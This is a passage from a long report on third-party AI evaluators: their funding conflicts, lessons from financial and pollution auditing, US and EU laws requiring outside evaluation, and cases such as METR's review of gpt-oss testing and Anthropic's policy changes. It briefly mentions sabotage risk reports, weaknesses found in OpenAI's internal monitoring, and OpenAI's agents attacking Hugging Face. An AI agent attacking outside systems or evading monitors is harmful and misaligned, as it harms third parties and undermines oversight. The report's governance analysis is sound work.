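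Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed that METR ultimately depends for funding on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic. His post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify his claims. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos, citing Forbes, puts the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

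The suspected link between that stake and METR is Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Gyges writes that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and that it funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would end up at METR, but says he can't prove it. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

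Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew and Packard foundations, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. The list doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but it also mentions "many others".

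This evidence shows that the people and funders are connected, which METR doesn't deny. It doesn't show that a funder influenced a finding, or that METR's income rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. But a foundation has more to give away when its shares gain value, so Moskovitz's reply doesn't completely remove the conflict. METR's findings don't settle the matter either, because its report that Anthropic's research had sped up was awkward for a company calling for restraint but might have pleased an investor.

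Bak-Coleman makes a broader argument about structure rather than anyone's intentions. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell. His argument is fair as it applies to public trust, which METR's own policy treats as the test. It shows less about accuracy, since a report can be right even if its readers have reason to doubt it.

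Shared beliefs might influence an evaluator's work more than financial ties do. Many people at both Anthropic and METR think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. That won't necessarily make METR lenient, and might make it stricter, but it affects which questions METR asks. METR studies loss of control, which also worries Anthropic. Evaluators who all share that concern could examine it thoroughly and neglect other dangers.

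Disclosure doesn't help much with this, because declaring a belief doesn't remove it. A better remedy, suggested in the open letter, is for companies to embed several organisations with different views and let them explain publicly where they disagree. Gyges proposes more specifically that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, which METR could do without any company's permission.

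METR also receives government money. The UK AI Security Institute supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help on loss of control. This money makes METR less dependent on private donors with ties to AI companies. But the European contract also means METR advises a regulator while working inside companies that the regulator oversees. Each job may well help METR do the other, provided that it tells each side about its obligations to the other.

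### Judging one's own advice

SaferAI graded the framework it had helped G42 write, and it disclosed this conflict of interest. The disclosure alone doesn't show whether G42 paid for the help. Readers would also want to know who funds a grader, because a donor with shares in one company has an interest in how that company's rivals rank.

SaferAI could reduce the problem without changing its criteria. It could leave companies it has advised out of the ranking, or have someone outside SaferAI score them. It could also publish its advice. If the advice was confidential, SaferAI would need the company's consent, which it could ask for before agreeing to help.

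METR's conflict is less direct. It helped to start responsible scaling policies and now reviews risk reports that companies write under them, so it could be reluctant to conclude that its own idea isn't working. There is little sign of this so far, since METR has criticised both Anthropic's risk reports and its own example framework. But those criticisms were about particular documents. Someone who didn't help to invent these frameworks would be better placed to judge whether companies should govern themselves through them at all.

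Accenture could run into the same problem. Its press release describes a team that will work alongside Anthropic's internal teams and test Anthropic's safeguards. If Faculty's staff recommend a fix for a weak safeguard and later retest it, they will be evaluating their own advice. Having different people do the retest would help, and hiring a different organisation would help more.

### What research on auditors suggests

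Companies have long paid accountants to check their books, so a fee doesn't automatically make a review worthless. But the arrangement has sometimes failed badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 let American companies keep paying their auditors but added rules to protect the auditors' independence. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of the board, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. It also restricted companies from hiring members of their audit team into top financial jobs within a year of working on the audit. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic looks more like auditing before the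 act than after it.

Research on whether fees corrupt auditors gives mixed results. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examines auditors of financially distressed companies, who had to decide whether to warn investors that the company might not survive. Auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give that warning. The researchers thought that fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation kept auditors honest.

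Evidence from credit ratings suggests the opposite. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines a change in the 1970s, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's began to charge the companies that issue bonds instead of investors. Its rival Moody's already charged the issuers. Before the change, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Afterwards, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Both agencies had reputations to protect, but that apparently did not keep ratings from rising.

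The most useful evidence for AI comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

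Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much. They would be the hardest part to copy in AI, because two teams can measure the same chimney, but experts with the same evidence about an AI company may disagree in good faith.

Company-paid review can work if the reviewer faces consequences for being wrong. An accountant who misses a fraud can face lawsuits and inspectors. An AI evaluator's mistakes are harder to expose while so much of the evidence stays private, so a fee from the company is a greater threat to an AI evaluator's independence than to an accountant's. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an auditor's worry after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

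### Who else could pay?

Anthropic has already accepted that it shouldn't be the long-term source of the money. There are four main alternatives, and some of them can be combined:

| Arrangement | Where the money comes from | Who would choose the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Voluntary gifts from donors or companies | The fund's managers, or still the company | Contributors can stop paying |
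| Levy | A compulsory charge on developers | Whoever the law names | Needs a law |
| Assigned auditors | Any of the others | A regulator or a lottery | The evaluator may lack the right skills |
| Public body | Taxes or a levy | The government | Political pressure |

A pooled fund could start soonest because it needs no legislation. The companies could afford it. At its recent pace, METR would raise about $142 million a year, which is less than Anthropic alone expects to invest in this kind of work. If Anthropic paid its share into a fund whose managers it couldn't appoint or dismiss, the money could support several evaluators without making any of them Anthropic's supplier.

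But a fund that relies on voluntary contributions is vulnerable to the companies it is supposed to hold to account. A company unhappy with an evaluator's report could give less to the fund the next year. A levy removes that option. The United States funds its inspectors of audit firms this way, mostly through a charge on listed companies.

Neither a fund nor a levy would help much if the company still picked its evaluator, because it could choose the most lenient one and evaluators would know that. Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants the government to license evaluators because he fears that those who depend on AI companies for revenue would "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence could keep out incompetent evaluators, but lenient ones might still get most of the work if companies could choose among licence holders. The experiment in Gujarat is a good argument for assigning evaluators to companies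 instead.

Assigning evaluators is difficult when so few organisations are qualified. Some specialise in biology and others in interpretability, so a regulator would have to match them to tasks rather than choose at random. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, which could easily happen if one office chose every evaluator.

A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute doesn't need fees from companies, but its budget depends on politicians, and it could be reluctant to criticise companies that its government wants to attract. It would also need companies to give it access, which public funding doesn't provide. METR already has funding from outside the companies, but it still felt it had to stay on good terms with them.

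Companies and evaluators have discussed a measure that could make this dependence worse. Reuters reported that, to protect trade secrets, an evaluator embedded at one company might have to agree not to work inside another at the same time. If the rule covered whole organisations and not only individual staff, each evaluator would depend on a single company for inside access, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside. A rule for individuals only would protect the secrets nearly as well and still let METR send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI.

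## What does the law require of outside evaluation?

METR has to stay on good terms with a company to be invited back. A law could remove that need by requiring the company to give an evaluator access. Illinois has passed such a law, but the audits it requires don't start until 2028. Other governments have mostly required companies to publish their promises, or asked them to volunteer for outside checks.

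| Rule | Status in autumn 2026 | Outside evaluation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with two exceptions | None for staying out of the Code; fines for breaching the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act due in January 2027 | No audit; companies describe how they use outsiders | None for going without an audit |
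| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No audit; the state will designate and register evaluators | Removal from the register |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee in September | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest companies, also a review of adequacy | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
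| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Companies agree to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

### The European Code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to reduce any large-scale risks. The Act does not specify whether the company or an outsider must do the testing.

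The Code of Practice is narrower and voluntary. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, its chairs call it a tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act, but not for declining to sign the Code.

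Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter gives signatories a more specific duty to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The drafters later discussed dropping the requirement but kept it in the final text, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

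A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, which avoids repeating the same work for every minor update. The developer makes this comparison itself, based partly on benchmark scores, but METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol show how little evaluators may learn from a very capable model's score. When METR made a similar comparison to extend its judgement of GPT-5 to a later model, it had to rely on OpenAI for information about the training.

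The other exception applies if a company can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The European think tank interface wanted outside assessments by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an evaluator had failed. It accepted that there were still few evaluators but thought a firm requirement would encourage new ones to start. The exception could reward a company for offering poor terms. If a company gives evaluators little time and no right to publish, good ones may refuse the job, and the company can then claim it found nobody.

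### California and New York stop short of an audit

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act uses much the same template. Both states require companies to explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A company can comply even if the role it describes for outsiders is very small.

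California added two laws on evaluators in September 2026. The sponsor of SB 813 presents it as the first framework of its kind in the country (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). By January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", evaluators with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. But *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) expressly states that no developer has to hire one. Companies have some reason to do so voluntarily, because an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

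The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only people on a state register may audit the controls that a company needs in order to comply with Californian law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) deals directly with several of the conflicts of interest that have troubled evaluators:

- An auditor may not judge its own work, including any process or control that it helped to design for the company.
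- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit.
- Nobody may audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

Under these rules, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to leave the assessment or end the talks. An organisation that had designed a company's testing process could not audit that process. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature weakened this rule so that it applies only during the audit. An evaluator can therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

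The register may also omit much of evaluators' current work. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports to assess whether the company's argument is sound, not whether its controls comply with Californian law, so these reviews probably fall outside AB 1405. A review of whether Anthropic had followed its own framework would be more likely to be covered, because SB 53 requires the company to follow it.

California has thus begun to prepare a profession of outside evaluators before requiring anyone to use them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

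### What an Illinois auditor will be able to see

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires a yearly audit that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

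The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the law. An auditor could then check for discrepancies between the public and unredacted versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. The audit covers compliance with a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor might have to report such a discrepancy. The company could still defend a statement that was reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

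The act entitles auditors to materials, but it doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct access to models. An auditor who wanted to question an engineer might need the company's agreement. The company can also ban note-taking and copying, and make the auditor read everything on its premises.

The auditor's report must cover whether the company has "substantially complied", any material deviations, the company's internal controls and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

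State officials also get the redacted copy, and the audit provisions entitle them to nothing more, even on request. Without going to court, the attorney general may therefore be no more able than an ordinary reader to check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

A company that skips the audit, makes a prohibited misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share. Publication of an unfavorable audit is probably a bigger deterrent than the penalty.

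### Keeping a weak promise

Under the Illinois act, an auditor checks whether a company has met the act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but the company decides how strict to be on each.

For example, in May 2025 Anthropic loosened its rules on security against insiders a week before releasing a model those rules covered. If the Illinois rules had applied, Anthropic could have published the new text with a justification and then released the model. An auditor would have compared the company's security with the loosened requirements and, if the two matched, reported full compliance, even if an insider could have stolen the model as easily as before.

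Someone judging adequacy would start from the danger instead. They would ask how an insider might steal the model, how much harm the theft could cause, and whether the remaining protection was enough. They could conclude that Anthropic had kept its promise and that the promise was too weak. (They could also agree with Anthropic that the old requirement was excessive. Loosening a rule isn't always a mistake.)

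A compliance audit is still useful because an auditor could catch a lapse such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without the usual testing report, and wouldn't have to determine how dangerous the model was. Compliance is also much easier to judge consistently, since two auditors with the same documents should usually agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised.

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A commitment to test "regularly" is much harder to break than a commitment to test every model every three months, which a company could violate four times a year. Companies were already moving towards vaguer language before any state could fine them for a breach, and a compliance audit on its own could speed this up. Regulators can limit this by setting minimum requirements for a framework or by having somebody judge whether it is good enough.

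### The federal bill would do both

The FRONTIER Act would do both. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). On 9 September, the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so companies had no duties under it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

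The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit of developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The provisions closely resemble those of Illinois, but would also give the auditor access to staff and systems. The Commerce Department, rather than the auditor, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

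Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the department. It would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, for models in internal use as well as released ones. The process would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the government at the same time.
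2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about any recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company passes the main findings and that opinion to the government, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. If there is no such risk, the bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommended fix, though the department could require some fixes through its regulations.

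The bill also addresses two of the evaluators' main complaints about access, and would give verifiers stronger backing than any outside evaluator has today. Verifiers would have to describe any material limits on what they could see. Officials could ask for the unredacted report, and the department could review redactions that seemed too broad.

The standard for adequacy is much less convincing. Under the bill, a company has reduced the risk enough if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Nobody has reliable estimates of either. A verifier who expected AI to cure many diseases could approve a model with a considerable chance of causing a disaster, while a more sceptical one could reject it. The risk tolerances SaferAI asks for also require probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably, but they at least don't let large benefits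 cancel out a large risk.

Verifiers might also be too lenient, since companies would choose among the licence holders. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the company had ignored the verifier's warning about the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, expects a market in which former company engineers and other experts set up as verifiers and build track records. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could have a spotless record for years.

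Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might persuade more organisations to take on the work, because a single claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit. But fear of lawsuits may help keep accountants honest. The bill would remove most of that fear for verifiers and rely on the threat of losing a licence instead.

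### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has none of these legal mechanisms, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

OpenAI counted all four of its agreements with outside assessors towards the accord, even the one with Goodfire, which mainly serves its own researchers. OpenAI may have done more than the accord required, but no regulator exists to judge whether it did. The accord can still influence companies, since executives who have publicly promised an outside check may find it awkward to refuse one. It also had an advantage over the FRONTIER Act that autumn because companies could act on it immediately.

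### Evaluators who help to write the rules

Governments writing these rules need advice from people who understand frontier models, and some of those people also evaluate the companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for the safety chapter. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had co-written GovAI's rubric for grading safety frameworks a year earlier. None of the nine came from METR or SaferAI, though the drafting was open to many other participants. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes working group discussions open to everyone in the Code's plenary, separate workshops for developers, and plans for workshops with civil society.

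METR has a more direct role in applying the rules. It has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control, and it has written an example framework based on the Code. The office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. METR could therefore help the office understand a risk, give companies an example of how to manage it, and then test their models for it.

SaferAI's best-documented role is in technical standards, through its founder's work with ISO/IEC and with CEN-CENELEC, which writes European standards to support the AI Act. These European standards could eventually matter more than the Code, because a company that follows an officially recognised one can rely on doing so as evidence that it meets the corresponding parts of the Act. Committees write the standards, so it is hard to tell how much any one expert has changed them.

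A California law, SB 813, requires the state agency to consult AI auditors as appropriate when it writes the criteria for designating them, and to consider standards that auditors and AI companies have published. AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, is an obvious candidate. The agency's working groups must also include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety.

Developers have also contributed ideas. The Foundation for American Innovation traces the FRONTIER Act's market of licensed verifiers partly to a 2023 proposal by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

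Governments have good reasons to use evaluators in this way. Most other people with detailed knowledge of frontier models work for the developers, so a government that excluded evaluators would depend even more on the companies it wants to regulate. Evaluators also know from experience where a loosely written rule will fail. Someone who was given four days for a five-day test, or had to leave out evidence without telling readers, can explain why a right to "reasonable access" isn't enough. Advising a regulator also takes much less staff time than testing every model.

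The objection is that a handful of people could end up defining the danger, choosing how to measure it, advising the regulator and judging the companies. Any mistake they made would then affect all of this work. If a regulator adopted the eight-hour time horizon from METR's example framework, for instance, METR would be the natural organisation to measure it. METR's estimates have wide margins of error, which it explains carefully in its reports, and these would make it uncertain whether a company had broken the law.

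Evaluators also stand to gain from rules that require evaluation. Their advice on those rules may still be right, but this is a reason for governments to publish it and to get a second opinion from people who wouldn't do the resulting work. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. California's ban on auditing one's own work covers what an auditor has built for a company, but not rules the auditor helped the state write.

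## Do developers change course because of evaluators?

When a company credits an outside evaluator with improving its safety work, the credit alone doesn't tell readers whether the company did anything it wouldn't have done anyway. There are four kinds of influence, and each needs different evidence:

| Influence | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Advice given | The recommendation itself, or confirmation from both sides |
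| Advice adopted | A later change that matches the recommendation |
| A safeguard that works better | Tests of the safeguard before and after the change, preferably by an outsider |
| A changed release decision | A record of what the company had planned to do before it heard from the evaluator |

A change that follows an evaluator's advice may still have other causes. The company may have already planned it, or an accident, a competitor or a lawsuit may have pushed the company in the same direction. Dates and earlier drafts help narrow down the causes, but companies rarely publish drafts.

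### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

The best-documented case is METR's advice on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download the model and retrain it to ignore its safety training, and OpenAI can't take it back. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tested whether an attacker could push it past the "High" threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

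METR (2025) published its account in October, eleven weeks after the release. It had received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. Each had to either help draw out the model's dangerous capabilities or add further tests.

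METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The limits on METR's work made its advice easier to use, but they also excluded any proposal that would have taken months.

METR made 17 recommendations and classified six as highly urgent:

| Subject | OpenAI implemented | Of the urgent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's capabilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
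| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | None |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI put the total at nine, perhaps because it included an urgent recommendation that METR considered only partially addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find and fix the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as High could therefore depend heavily on this one test.

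| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and reran all the models |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores rise when the model gets more computing power or attempts | Published this for one test, by METR's count; OpenAI says it did so for both biology and cyber |
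| State what money, skill and data the attacker has | Defined the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from failures due to lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained its use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

The missing criteria matter most, because without them an outsider can't tell how close a score came to the threshold. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the subject again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning it had fixed them before seeing the results. Pre-registration only prevents a company from changing its thresholds afterwards if someone else can check them. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

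### What OpenAI declined

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the advice from all the outside reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations and gave its reasons for declining three that reviewers had labelled urgent:

- Let the model make several attempts at every test and use the best one. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from rerunning everything.
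- Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because it only partly reflects real laboratory work. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information, and that broader changes to its criteria were outside the scope of this release.
- Measure how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

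These are reasonable technical replies, though the second also shows how little room the review left for questioning the criteria themselves. The model card doesn't identify who made each recommendation. METR believed OpenAI had at least partially addressed all six of its own urgent ones, so these three probably came from other reviewers. (The two organisations' counts don't quite fit together. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers made five recommendations, six of them urgent.)

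OpenAI also declined eight of METR's less urgent recommendations. One of these was a proposed safeguard, a kind of advice that only an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had allowed. OpenAI explained its decisions to METR, but METR's public account doesn't list the eight recommendations or the explanations.

### Did the advice affect the release?

METR's advice improved the testing. OpenAI added training data and a new set of questions on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own work and that aren't available online. No model reached OpenAI's indicative threshold on those questions. But better testing doesn't always make a company more cautious. The extra training could have made gpt-oss look more dangerous, but the corrections to ProtocolQA made models look less dangerous by lowering scores that had been too high.

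OpenAI would probably have done some version of this testing without METR, since it had already designed the method and tried it on o4-mini, but it is less likely to have made all the same improvements. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which was below the High threshold, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". METR therefore helped strengthen the evidence for releasing the model. There is no public sign that its advice nearly stopped or delayed the release.

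Scores from before and after the review would show how much difference the advice made, but OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. It had METR remove a passage from the October account referring to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions.

SecureBio's tests were more directly relevant to the release. OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to the biological abilities that open models already had. SecureBio found that the retrained model generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model, though R1 had not been retrained in the same way. OpenAI followed up by comparing gpt-oss with two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI might have made that comparison even without SecureBio's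 finding. It is not known what OpenAI would have done if those two models had not come out in time.

### Repairs and rewritten reports

Outside evaluators tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026 and found weaknesses, and OpenAI reported repairs that the evaluators had not verified, according to CNA. OpenAI was already expanding the system, so it might have fixed some of the weaknesses anyway. But the evaluators described several of the vulnerabilities as new, and OpenAI said the findings "helped strengthen safeguards". This is good evidence that OpenAI acted on the findings. Somebody would have to repeat the tests to show that the monitoring now works better.

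Reviews have most visibly affected Anthropic's written arguments. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its public sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to resemble the revised version METR had reviewed in March. Anthropic had already released the model by then, so the review could improve the report but not affect the decision to release.

METR's advice on surveys may have had less effect. Six months after METR recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys to Anthropic, the company's productivity figures still came from informal Slack polls and interviews, The Indian Express reported. This is only a hint that Anthropic had not followed the recommendation, because the redacted evidence could include a better survey.

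Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, five days after METR published its findings. It is unclear from the timing whether METR influenced the announcement. Anthropic had signalled it before METR published and based it on its own forecasts, but METR's evaluators had been discussing the evidence with Anthropic's staff since August and may have influenced them in private. Declaring a threshold met is also different from slowing down.

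### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Companies have also moved away from evaluators' original proposals. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. The order matters because a company that defines a limit after building a model can set the limit just above what the model can do.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had promised to define ASL-4 but had not done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy, which contained the promise, was outdated. A revision in October 2024, months before the release, had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define them in advance.

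After the article appeared, Anthropic said that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The correction is fair, but the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, and the new policy didn't include these in the same detail. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards, but outsiders had no published tests, set in advance, to check this against.

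As a precaution, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them, because it could not clearly rule out the danger.

ARC Evals had wanted outsiders to be able to see that nobody changed such a policy in haste or in secret. Anthropic published a marked-up copy that discussed this change, but its main list of revisions did not mention it explicitly. Outside evaluators have no say in the procedure Anthropic's spokesperson described, in which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

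### The end of the pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic had also hoped that the industry would agree on the risks, but it had not. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

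GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards in the new policy, and that it promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. But Anthropic turned some demanding measures, including a high level of protection against theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

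Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, reviewed an early draft. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes him as saying the change showed that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up. AI Coachella Valley (2026) summarises his concern that danger could build up gradually without crossing a clear threshold. Neither account includes what he advised Anthropic to change. METR had a chance to comment, but there is no public evidence that it altered the policy, and Anthropic dropped the pledge.

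The decision goes against the main idea of ARC Evals' 2023 proposal. ARC Evals had allowed an exception, under strict conditions, for companies with dangerous competitors, but Anthropic removed the general promise instead of using that exception.

Competition and the lack of regulation would probably have led Anthropic to this decision whatever METR thought. The new policy gave evaluators more to examine, because a risk report sets out an argument they can challenge in detail. But a critical finding now has less force, since Anthropic no longer promises to pause if one is bad enough.

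Google DeepMind and xAI both weakened parts of their frameworks after SaferAI's first ratings, so its grades don't appear to have prevented such changes there either.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI changed much more in the months after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but several causes overlapped.

| Change | Date | Most likely main cause | Possible part played by evaluators |
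|---|---|---|---|
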